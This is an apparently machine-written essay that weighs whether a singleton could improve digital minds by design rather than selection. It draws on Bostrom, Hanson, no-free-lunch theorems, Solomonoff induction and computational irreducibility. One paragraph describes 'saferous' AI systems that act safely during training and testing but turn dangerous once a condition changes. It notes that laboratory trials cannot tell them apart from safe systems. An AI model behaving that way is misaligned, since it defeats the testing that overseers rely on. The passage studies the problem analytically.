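# Whether design can replace selection: no-free-lunch theorems, computational irreducibility and the need for experiment

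## The argument and its terms

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether it began as a detailed scan of a human brain or as an artificial intelligence. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind in moments, change something in the copy, and run both. If many digital minds are free to copy themselves, the kinds that copy themselves most, or earn the most to pay for the computing their copies use, will eventually make up most of the population. This is selection in roughly the biologist's sense, because variants differ, some last longer or leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the difference.

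In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A singleton that rules many copyable minds can let them compete, or it can freeze competition and improve the minds by design. Freezing competition here means ending open rivalry and unplanned copying. Improving minds by design means that the singleton's engineers work out which changes would make a mind better, and make them.

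One objection to freezing is that nobody, not even a singleton with all the power it could want, can foresee which designs will work. On this view, someone has to try different versions and keep the best, which is selection. A singleton would therefore still need selection, even if it called it something else.

### Why a singleton might stop competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) makes the case for intervening by describing two ways in which competition could go wrong even as minds and societies grew more complex. In the first, uploads (minds copied from human brains into computers) outsource more and more of their functions to separate modules. They start with tasks such as arithmetic and speech, and eventually hand over decisions about their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables, are less efficient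 and lose ground over time. The result might be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone leave copies of themselves.

Bostrom claims only that there is no strong reason for or against thinking that competition leads to either outcome by default. The worry is sharper for digital minds than for humans because a population of uploads could double in days or less. Even a civilization that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying would increase its population exponentially. Income per mind would therefore fall until few could afford another copy.

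Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is for the singleton to prevent unwanted variants from arising at all. Error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copying errors negligible. But minds also swap modules, install new capacities, mature, and pick up ideas from one another, and such changes can combine into effects nobody can fully predict. Ruling out all such effects might require a ban on individual experimentation and on any social reorganization, creating a "fossilized world" that Bostrom finds undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to do it.

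His preferred remedy is to change the fitness function, the relation between a mind's traits and the number of copies it leaves. The authorities could tax outsourcing and subsidize the minds worth having, which he calls eudaemonic. Only a singleton could sustain this policy. A smaller power that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind neighbours that did not, and selection would resume among the powers themselves.

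So Bostrom's singleton leaves selection in place but decides what it rewards. It "need not prohibit novelty and experimentation", since it can intervene later if a development turns out badly. In his 2005 note, he even allows that a superintelligent singleton might run evolutionary algorithms, programs that vary candidate solutions and keep the better ones, to increase diversity among its subjects. He does not go as far as a full freeze, partly because of the same limit on foresight that the objection relies on.

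In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers the wider question of whether anyone will steer the future at all. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The paper is mostly about coordination. A world government, strong agreements among many powers, or weapons that favour the defender could each hold off competitive pressure. Assadi adds in a footnote that choosing a future also requires extensive knowledge of the long-run consequences of actions, and that whether anyone can have that knowledge is "very much open to doubt". Assadi does not pursue this doubt, which is roughly where the objection to freezing begins.

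### Dumb and managed evolution

In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasts two ways of keeping a culture adaptive. He writes about human cultures rather than digital minds, but the contrast applies to both. "Dumb" evolution doesn't require anyone to understand anything, but it does require enough variety among cultures, enough selection pressure, and an environment that does not change too fast. "Managed" evolution requires each culture to coordinate and use reason to pursue a goal that fits well enough with adaptation. This takes competent governance, and Hanson thinks no one has yet proven a mechanism that supplies it.

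Overcoming Bias' *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* gives Hanson's rough numbers for the decline of blind selection. A few centuries ago, it says, the world held hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them exposed to frequent war, plague and famine, in an economy that took a millennium to double. Those cultures have since merged into a hundred or so national ones and then into a few world cultures, which almost never die, and the economy now doubles every twenty years. If Hanson is right, humanity drifted into a position where blind selection no longer keeps its basic norms healthy. A singleton that froze competition among digital minds would deliberately put itself in the same position, and everything would then depend on the quality of its management.

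Overcoming Bias' *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* reviews four authors, from the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1971 to the biologist David Sloan Wilson in 2019, who wanted people to manage cultural evolution consciously. Hanson objects that none of them offers a concrete way to make leaders do this rather than pretend to while serving themselves. Skinner proposed trusting scientists because their colleagues check their results quickly. In Overcoming Bias' *Skinner’s One Ring To Rule Culture*, Hanson writes that giving academic social scientists total social power is risky, to say the least. He concedes that a great risk would remain even with futarchy, the governance mechanism he invented.

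### The five premises

Suppose a singleton runs a million copies of a research mind, version A, that looks for better battery materials. Its engineers propose version B, which pursues an unpromising hypothesis twice as long before dropping it. The planner is whoever decides which versions the engineers make and test, and which the singleton keeps and copies. Here the planner is the singleton itself. If the planner uses a model of how persistence affects discovery to adopt B before anyone has built it, that is design. Foresight is the prediction that design relies on, made without running B in the world. If the planner instead runs B for a month to learn how it does, in a simulated laboratory or a real one, that is a trial. If it then deletes whichever version found fewer materials and makes a million copies of the other, each as persistent as the original, that is a round of selection.

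The objection to freezing, set out in full, has five premises:

1. Without competition, improvement must come from design.
2. Design needs foresight.
3. Foresight has limits in principle, which more effort or intelligence would not remove.
4. So the planner must try variants in the world.
5. Trying variants and keeping the best is selection.

The conclusion is that nothing can replace selection.

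Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since designing a thing means choosing it based on a model of how it will perform. The premise doesn't specify how much the planner must be able to predict. To choose B over A, the planner only has to know that B will find more materials, and a crude model may be enough to rank the two even if it can't predict how many B will find. Studies that compare predictions with the results of real experiments are relevant here because they measure how often predictions are good enough to act on.

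The mathematical results bear on premise 3. No-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that no method of prediction does better than any other across all possible problems. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can compute its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting data grow until a forecast is useless. Results like these can establish that foresight has limits, but that is a weak claim, because a planner that cannot predict what B will discover next year can still predict that a copy of A with half its memory deleted will do worse research. The argument works only if the limits apply to the choices that planners actually face, and a theorem about all possible problems does not show that they do.

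The step to premise 4 assumes that the planner wants improvement. A singleton content to keep version A forever could skip the trials, but the result would be Bostrom's fossilized world. The step also assumes that a trial has to happen in the world. A run in a simulator is a trial too, though it predicts what will happen in the world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run experiments and wait for the outcomes. They expect the wait to matter most for experiments that involve the physical universe and less for those run in simulation. They also describe an "evaluation problem", in which AI systems that improve their own successors might stall or get worse if feedback on new versions cannot grow as fast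 as the supply of them. These claims are informed judgement rather than measurement. Firmer evidence on premise 4 comes from theorems about the minimum number of trials any learner needs, and from what AI developers and laboratories do when they cannot predict a result.

How long a trial must run depends on what the planner wants to learn. Overcoming Bias' *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* distinguishes technology and business practice, where most consequences show up locally and soon, from norms and morals, whose effect on the health of a whole culture may stay hidden for decades or centuries. The research mind has traits of both kinds. A month-long trial might show whether B finds more materials, but not whether a society of a million copies of B will still care in fifty years about the things it was meant to care about. For traits like that, a planner may have to rely on foresight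 despite its limits.

Premise 5 holds in one formal sense. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one fixed function. Every day brings a new input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. This process is mathematically identical to Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner starts with a weight on each hypothesis and removes the ones that the data contradict. A planner who crosses ideas off a list is therefore doing the same calculation as one who deletes minds. That supports premise 5 but makes it a rather weak claim, since ordinary learning also counts as selection on this reading. Whether a testing programme is selection in the fuller sense depends on whether it meets biologists' criteria for a Darwinian population, whose members vary, inherit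 their traits and reproduce at rates that depend on those traits.

Another result from the same model is a problem for the argument for selection. If the starting population is spread evenly over every possible function, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Past trials give no information about the next input unless the population was biased towards the right kind of function from the start. Similarly, the planner can measure how B did in a month's trial, but that B will do well next year is still a prediction. The limits in premise 3 therefore apply to selection as well as to design.

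Premise 1 allows only two sources of improvement, design and selection. A planner who tests version A against version B fits neither very well, because the versions are not competing for anything they could win by their own efforts, and the planner did not know beforehand which was better. If "design" includes this kind of testing, design needs much less foresight than premise 2 implies. If it does not, there is a third source of improvement and premise 1 is false. A defender can replace "design" with "design or planned trials" in premise 1 and keep most of the argument. But it is then an argument for selection carried out by a planner, and people who hear that nothing can replace selection may take it to mean something stronger.

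### Three readings of the conclusion

On the mildest reading, the planner must run at least some versions before trusting them. The first four premises, as repaired, are enough to establish this if the limits on foresight apply to at least some of the choices the planner cares about. This reading still allows the planner to rely almost entirely on design and test B only once, at the end, to catch problems the model did not predict.

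A stronger reading is that selection by a planner is needed. Over the long run the planner must keep making variants, testing them and copying the better ones, because no model will ever be good enough to replace this process. This reading requires premise 5 and limits on foresight that recur as the minds improve. Hanson expects something like it for cultures. In *Directed Culture Trials*, on Overcoming Bias, he says healthy cultural evolution must involve a lot of experimentation, but he expects it to look more like the directed trials of farming, medicine and product development than like random large variation. A new product idea often passes through five stages of testing, from concept tests and prototypes to field and market trials, before it competes with rivals on the open market.

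The strongest reading is that open competition among self-copying minds is needed. Versions A and B would each earn enough to keep running and copy themselves when they could afford to, and nobody would pick the winner. None of the five premises establishes this. It requires the further claim that many rivals will find better variants, or judge them better, than one planner could. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about markets. Assadi's paper helps to distinguish open competition from selection by a planner. Its criterion is whether some actor set up the competition for a purpose or it emerged from uncoordinated actions, so a tournament that the planner stages between A and B, and can call off, still counts as selection by a planner.

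The sources that favour control give some support to the further claim. Bostrom points out that a state which stagnates today may lose ground to other states, lose people to emigration, or absorb techniques developed elsewhere, and that these correctives would not operate in a bad singleton. A good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside its borders to reduce the hazard. Hanson raises a related worry in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, where he argues that stronger governance would let places manage with less competition, so that those pursuing bad goals would decline faster and those pursuing good ones would recover faster. He thinks this spread would be adaptive in the long run. But that requires many places to choose among, and a singleton is only one. His own proposals for deliberate evolution all rely on strong selection among market traders who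 bet on what will succeed, so competition could continue among forecasts about the minds even if the minds themselves stopped competing.

Freezing would lose its purpose only if open competition were necessary. A planner who has to run trials or select can still decide what counts as success, which is the control that Bostrom wanted the singleton to have. But that control helps only if the planner measures the right thing. If it scores its research minds by the materials they find, B may win because it never stops working. By making a million copies of B, the planner would then have bred the drudges of Bostrom's second scenario.

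## No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, no method of search or prediction does better on average than choosing at random. They make precise a doubt about learning from experience that goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume. They also seem to be the strongest possible support for premise 3, that foresight has limits in principle.

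A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose the singleton's engineers have sketched three designs for a new research mind, with a small, a medium and a large memory. If 1 stands for a design that works and 0 for one that fails, there are eight possible worlds, from 000, in which all three fail, to 111, in which all three work. In world 011, the small design fails and the other two work.

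### Predicting an untested design

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considers a learner that sees the right answers for some inputs and has to guess the rest. He counts only mistakes on unseen inputs and weights them equally. For any two learning algorithms, there are then, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which the first has the lower expected error as there are on which the second does. If every target is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error.

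In the example, suppose the engineers test the small design, which fails, and the medium one, which works. Only worlds 010 and 011 fit these results, and they disagree about the large design. Whether an engineer believes that more memory is better or the opposite, that belief will be right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other. Ebtekar and colleagues show that, in general, if a learner has seen m of n inputs and there are k possible answers, then k^(n−m) functions still fit the data. At any unseen input, each of the k answers is correct for an equal share of those functions.

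The restriction to unseen inputs matters because, if the same inputs keep coming back, a learner that remembers the answers beats one that doesn't, assuming only that the answers stay the same. The result also depends on the scoring. In a working-paper version of the article, Wolpert notes that algorithms do differ in advance if the penalty is, for example, the squared error. An engineer who guesses 0.5 for the large design then loses 0.25 whatever happens, while one who guesses 0 or 1 loses 0.5 on average. This advantage comes only from hedging, and even with squared error, any algorithm does no better on average than a randomized version of itself.

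In cross-validation, scientists hold back part of the data, let each candidate method predict it, and keep the method that predicts best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts worst. The theorem implies that, over all possible targets, each procedure beats the other equally often. Wolpert (2020) concedes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that targets on which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to produce, and that it's hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He concludes that scientists must share some assumption about which problems the world contains, though nobody has yet formalized it.

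### Searching for a design that works

Wolpert and Macready (1997) prove the corresponding result for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A search algorithm evaluates one input at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs and values, which is always true on a digital computer, and it doesn't count repeated trials of the same input. For any two algorithms and any number of trials, the probability of finding a particular sequence of values, summed over all possible functions, is the same. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average over all possible functions for both algorithms.

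The table lists the trial on which each of two searchers first finds a working design. One searcher starts with the smallest memory and the other with the largest.

| World (small, medium, large) | Smallest first | Largest first |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never |
| 001 | 3rd | 1st |
| 010 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 011 | 2nd | 1st |
| 100 | 1st | 3rd |
| 101 | 1st | 1st |
| 110 | 1st | 2nd |
| 111 | 1st | 1st |

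Both searchers succeed within two trials in six of the eight worlds, but the one that starts small misses 001 and the one that starts large misses 100. A searcher that waited for the first result before choosing its second trial would also succeed in six, because whichever design it tried next would work in exactly half of the worlds still possible.

Trials still help in this setting. A planner that has to commit to a design without any trials picks a working one in four worlds out of eight. With one trial, it can keep the tested design if it works and switch to another if it doesn't, which succeeds in six worlds. With two trials, it succeeds in seven. Under the theorem, all ways of choosing the next trial are equally good, but two trials are still better than one. This setting is the most favorable one for the argument for selection, because in a world without any regularities, only testing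 helps. But improving anything this way takes a great many trials. If one design in a billion works and nothing indicates where it is, the planner will need about a billion trials.

Wolpert and Macready extend the result to functions that change during the search. Averaged over all possible changes to the function, the search algorithms again perform equally well, although they can be distinguished in advance under some scoring methods. A planner who tests designs today for use in a different environment tomorrow therefore needs an assumption about how the environment changes as well as one about the designs.

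### Whether real problems are like this

In his 2020 review, Wolpert treats the uniform average over problems as a tool for proving things about other distributions. He does not believe that all problems are equally likely. His more basic result is a formula for how well any search algorithm will do. In the example, let s(f) be 1 if a search succeeds in world f and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(f) be the probability of that world. The chance of success is the sum of P(f) × s(f) over all eight worlds. The searcher determines s but not P, so performance depends entirely on the total probability of the worlds where the search succeeds.

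Suppose the engineers are right that extra memory never turns a working design into a failing one. Then only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. If these are equally likely, a planner that starts with the largest design succeeds on its first trial in three worlds out of four, compared with one out of four for a planner that starts with the smallest. The engineers can also predict some results. Once they have seen the small design fail and the medium one work, they know without building the large one that it works.

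Not all knowledge helps in this way. Suppose instead that the engineers know that exactly one design works, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. This rules out five worlds, but every order of search still succeeds within two trials in two of the remaining three. Igel and Toussaint discuss the exact condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All searchers tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set gives a function in the set. Such sets are rare. In the example, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of worlds qualify, and with four designs instead of three, 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

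For problems whose inputs are real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that all searchers perform equally well only in a few extreme cases, such as functions that are constant. The original theorem still matters for real problems despite these results because, as Wolpert points out, showing that the world's problems are not evenly spread doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. If the engineers know that memory matters in one direction but not which one, starting large and starting small again perform equally well. Wolpert proves a general version of this, showing that searchers also perform equally well when compared across all possible distributions of problems. To choose between them, the planner needs a particular regularity that actually holds.

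*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) answers the objection that the theorems make general intelligence impossible. It argues that intelligence only has to work in worlds with regularities, since no skill could help anyone in a completely random world. An algorithm can then be better than others at the problems that such worlds contain and worse at the rest, which nobody needs to solve. Pfister and Jud add that the more assumptions are built into an algorithm, the more efficient it becomes on problems that fit them, and the greater the chance that the world doesn't fit them. I think this reading is right for the singleton's purposes, because the theorems rule out foresight without assumptions, and engineers who have spent years building minds already have some.

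### Why a track record is not enough

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that an engineer's confidence in her assumptions cannot ultimately come from their past success. Even if they held for the last fifty generations of minds, that alone does not make them likely to hold for the next. The proof treats each past problem, with all its answers, as a single item of data. In the example, suppose each generation of designs faces one of the eight worlds, numbered 0 to 7. The history of the generations is then itself a function from generation number to world number, so the earlier counting argument applies to it. If every history is equally likely, all eight worlds remain equally likely for the fifty-first generation, even after fifty in which extra memory never hurt.

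The engineer is surely right to trust her record to some extent. But her trust depends on the assumption that the next generation will resemble earlier ones, which she did not learn from the record. A record of how often such records have been reliable would have the same problem.

The result applies equally to people who distrust engineers and prefer selection. Selection has produced working organisms for billions of years without anyone understanding how, but that track record also supports a forecast about digital minds only if we assume that what worked for organisms will work for digital minds.

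### Why selection is no better off

The creatures from the previous section, which each compute one fixed function and die at their first mistake, illustrate this. In Ebtekar and colleagues' version, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the right output always equals the input. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the population starts out evenly spread over all possible functions, one creature in 19 survives each day, which leaves one in 6,859 after three days.

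All the survivors now give the right output for 4, 8 and 11. Suppose the input on the fourth day is 0. The survivors are split equally among the 19 possible outputs, so about 5% of them live, the same as on the first day. Selection has removed every hypothesis that the data contradict, as Bayesian updating would, but the remaining hypotheses still differ on every other input.

A slight bias is enough to change this. Suppose that one creature in a thousand starts out repeating its input, and the rest are spread evenly as before. The repeaters all survive the first three days and almost none of the others do, so by the fourth morning the repeaters make up about 87% of the population. About 88% of the creatures then survive the fourth day. Selection works very well here because the population contained a small surplus of repeaters before selection began.

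Now suppose the survival rule was different all along. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the output taken as the remainder after division by 19. This rule agrees with simple repetition at 4, 8 and 11, but gives 9 when the input is 0. The first three days go as before, and the repeaters again grow to 87% of the population. On the fourth day they all die, and fewer than 1% of the creatures survive, compared with 5% in a population with no bias. Selection had multiplied the repeaters because, for the first three days, they gave the same outputs as creatures following the correct rule.

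Real evolution starts from an uneven spread of functions. Molecules can form simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute turn up more often than others. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this gives evolution a useful bias from the beginning. Engineers' designs are also biased, for example by what the engineers know about earlier minds. Whether design or selection does better depends on which bias fits the world more closely, and the theorems can't be used to determine that.

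If anything, the search theorem counts against selection more than against design, because Wolpert and Macready's definition of search includes evolutionary algorithms. Averaged over all problems, a program that keeps the best candidates finds good ones no faster than a program that keeps the worst. The theorem does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which use knowledge of how a solution's parts affect its score to rule out whole groups of solutions without trying them. Engineers who can read a mind's code might do something similar, rejecting every version with a certain faulty part without running any of them. A planner that looks only at minds' scores gives up this advantage. The engineers' judgement that the part is faulty would still be a prediction, so the learning theorem would apply to it.

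Safety trials have the same problem. Ebtekar and colleagues define a "saferous" system as one that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous afterwards. If the condition holds throughout training, the training data fit a safe system and a saferous one equally well. A planner that tests a research mind in a laboratory for a month may keep it because it behaved well, but the trial can't show whether the mind would be safe outside laboratories. Competition between minds would not solve this, because the winners would also have been tested only under present conditions.

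### Specialists and generalists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorems to argue that no feasible system could be good at everything. They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive the tasks they are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is poor at chess by computer standards. They propose that developers aim for systems that adapt quickly to useful tasks, and they expect the best results from specialists, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry.

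Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to the claim about humans. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men hold that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable, and that this is what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

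That reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the theorems favor specialists. The theorems imply that better performance on some problems is offset by worse performance across all the others, but nearly all of the others have no usable pattern. A system could be excellent at both proteins and laundry and do worse only on problems that never come up. The paper's argument about resources is better. A system with a fixed budget of energy or computing can put all of it into one task or divide it between several. Whether dividing it hurts depends on the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure and harm when they conflict. Developers can find out which happens by measuring performance on the tasks involved, which they can't learn from a theorem about all possible problems.

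In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws a more careful conclusion, that it makes no sense to call a system general without naming the tasks, how often each comes up, and the resources available. He also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can be enough to make a general system no longer general. A planner would therefore need to attach a list of conditions to a finding such as "version B is better". If specialists turn out to be better, the singleton would have to maintain many kinds of mind, but it could still design each of them.

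### A bias towards short programs

Even if every learner needs a bias, some biases may be better than others in general. The best-known proposal for such a bias is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1964. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. Programs lose influence as their predictions fail, and the learner predicts by combining those that remain. A short program that repeats the input would start with far more weight than a longer one that computes the cubic rule above. This weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

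The mixture of programs also comes with a guarantee that holds for any data. Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/p) on each observation, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If the mixture gives the whole sequence of data x probability M(x), and a rival predictor with weight w in the mixture gives it probability ν(x), then M(x) is at least w × ν(x). Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss can exceed the rival's by at most log₂(1/w). For a rival whose program is 1,000 bits long, this is roughly 1,000 bits over the entire sequence, however long it gets. A predictor would lose about as much by giving even odds on a thousand coin tosses that its rival called correctly.

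The proposal has serious limits:

- Nobody can run it. Combining all programs would require knowing which of them will eventually produce an output, and no algorithm can work that out in every case.
- The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the cubic rule is shorter than repetition. Translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but with little data that number can outweigh everything the learner has seen. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any set of starting weights at all can count as a preference for simplicity in some code.
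- The guarantee covers predictors that can hedge by giving probabilities. If a learner has to commit to a yes or a no each time, there are sequences on which Solomonoff's method is wrong every time, while always answering yes or always answering no would be right at least half the time. A planner that has to choose between version A and version B is in that position.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to deal with the dependence on language by measuring program length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already look up. A program is short if it takes few instructions to find or build from the available code and data. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff's method from the same vantage point only if its code contains information about the data that the learner did not have. They also prove that no short procedure,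 even one that uses randomness, can reliably generate such information from nothing.

This modest result seems to me the most useful positive one for the planner. It shows that no realistic alternative would do much better with the same information, but not that the world is simple or that the method will predict well. Some evidence suggests that neural networks are biased towards simple functions before training, which may help to explain why they generalize, but Ebtekar and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Their optimum also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no planner has, to compute what each program predicts.

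### When the planner's assumption is wrong

Premise 3 is true in a limited form. Foresight depends on assumptions that nobody can justify without making further assumptions, and a planner with the wrong ones will fail. Suppose the engineers believe that extra memory never hurts, but the world is 110, so the large design fails. They test the small and medium designs, and each success makes them more confident in their false belief that the large one will work too. Neither more thought nor more computing power would correct them, because the two results fit 111 just as well as 110. They need to test the large design, or learn something else about the world that bears on it.

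So part of premise 4 in the argument for selection holds. A planner needs data to find out that it is wrong, and some of the data may have to come from trying variants. But the choice of variants matters. A planner that suspects its assumption would test the large design early, since the assumption could fail there, while one that kept making small changes to whatever worked last might not reach it for a long time. The number of trials needed to correct a mistake depends on how many alternatives the planner took seriously at the start. Independent rivals with different assumptions might be less likely to share a mistake, but that benefit would come from variety, which a planner could also get by employing engineers who disagree.

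## Computational irreducibility

A computationally irreducible process has no shortcut to its outcome, even for someone who knows its rules and starting state exactly. This obstacle would remain even if a planner had everything right, unlike a wrong assumption about the world, which can make a planner fail however long it thinks. If research minds are irreducible, an engineer with a complete and correct model of version B would still have to run B to learn what it does.

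The usual examples are elementary cellular automata, which are simple enough to work through on paper.

### Rule 30 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step all the cells change at once, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is Rule 30:

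| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is called rule 30 because the bottom line, 00011110, is 30 in binary. The physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?* that he came across it in 1981, when he ran all the rules of this kind on a computer, expecting simple rules to behave simply.

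Start with one black cell in an endless white row. Its neighbours are both white (010), so it stays black. The cell to its left has the combination 001 and the cell to its right has 100, so both turn black. At the next step the middle cell has black on both sides (111) and turns white. The first six rows, without the white cells around them, are:

```
          1
        1 1 1
      1 1 0 0 1
    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
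  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

These rows contain 1, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 9 black cells, with no obvious pattern, and later rows are no more regular. If the starting row is row 0, computing row 1,000 this way takes about a million cell updates.

Unlike Rule 30, Rule 90 has a known direct method for computing later rows. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start, so the rows between can be skipped. The same holds for every power of two, and six such jumps reach row 1,000. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, list Rule 90 among the rules for which reaching row n takes about n² operations step by step but only about n by a direct method.

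### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram claims that the outcomes of many processes cannot be found without working through the steps. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that computations in nature, human brains and AI systems are all at most equivalent in sophistication. To jump ahead of a process, a predictor would have to be systematically more sophisticated than the process, and the principle implies that no predictor is. Wolfram explicitly applies this to AI. If he is right, a superintelligent singleton would be no more able than anyone else to skip the steps.

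The principle is a conjecture. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) treats its most important component as the claim that any process that doesn't settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is universal, meaning that it can run any program given the right starting state. Mathematicians have shown universality for only a few cellular automata, and many people would dispute treating natural processes as cellular automata. The conjecture can't be right in quite that form, because Rule 90 neither settles down nor repeats when it starts from a single black cell, yet there is an easy shortcut for computing its later states. A complicated appearance is therefore poor evidence that a process is irreducible.

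### What mathematicians have proved

The best-understood case is Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) explains how to make Rule 110 run any program. The programmer encodes a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, in a starting row that has a central pattern with a repeating pattern on either side. In principle, version B could run as a Rule 110 automaton.

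Cook's original construction seemed to need exponentially more time than the machine it imitated. In 2006, Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough, meaning the slowdown grows no faster than a fixed power of the machine's running time, so predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC is the part of P that many processors can solve far faster in parallel. Every problem in P can be translated with little computation into any P-complete problem, so a large parallel speed-up for one P-complete problem would extend to every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

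A computer with one processor for each cell can update a whole row at once, so it reaches row one million in a million rounds. If P and NC differ, no reasonable number of extra processors can reduce this to a few hundred rounds for every starting row. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) states that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts". This goes further than the mathematics does, and it leaves out the condition that P differs from NC.

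P-completeness also allows for shortcuts that don't involve parallel processors. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata that take about nᵏ steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine, where k can be arbitrarily large. Predicting these automata is P-complete, but running the Turing machine directly would give the answer much sooner.

A different theorem gives a limit that doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Zwirn and Delahaye note that some functions take about n² log² n steps to compute and that no machine can compute them in n² steps. They conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by a factor of more than roughly log² n, because a faster one would compute those functions in n² steps. Since Rule 110 simulates such machines with only a polynomial slowdown, this seems to rule out a shortcut that works from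 every starting row and jumps as far ahead as the one for Rule 90.

These results apply only to methods that must work for every starting row. A particular program may still have a shortcut, even if it runs on Rule 110. No one has proved that Rule 30 is universal or P-complete, and it is thought to be irreducible because many people have looked for a pattern without finding one.

### Defining a shortcut

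"No shortcut" is surprisingly hard to define. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) starts with the figurative version, that no formula gives step n directly, and then takes up Wolfram's stricter one, that the only way to reach step n is to go through all the steps before it. The stricter version fails because a program could compute every row of a cellular automaton with the leftmost cell in the wrong colour and correct the mistake only at the end. Nobody would call that program a shortcut, even though it never produces the real intermediate rows.

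Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for this. Let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step program takes to produce all the rows up to row n. Another program follows approximately the same path if, on its way to row n, it writes down intermediate results in order, and a fixed second program can turn each of them into the corresponding true row. The time each conversion takes must become negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per row, as n grows. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row n for all n follows approximately the same path.

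They then prove that no program can be faster than the step-by-step one by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton produces, by definition, intermediate results that convert quickly into true rows. Adding these conversions gives a program that produces every row in order, so it takes at least about T(n). The conversions add almost nothing to the running time, so the original program must take about T(n) as well.

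The definition doesn't show that anything is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye leave that question open and list some candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn also mentions work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem.

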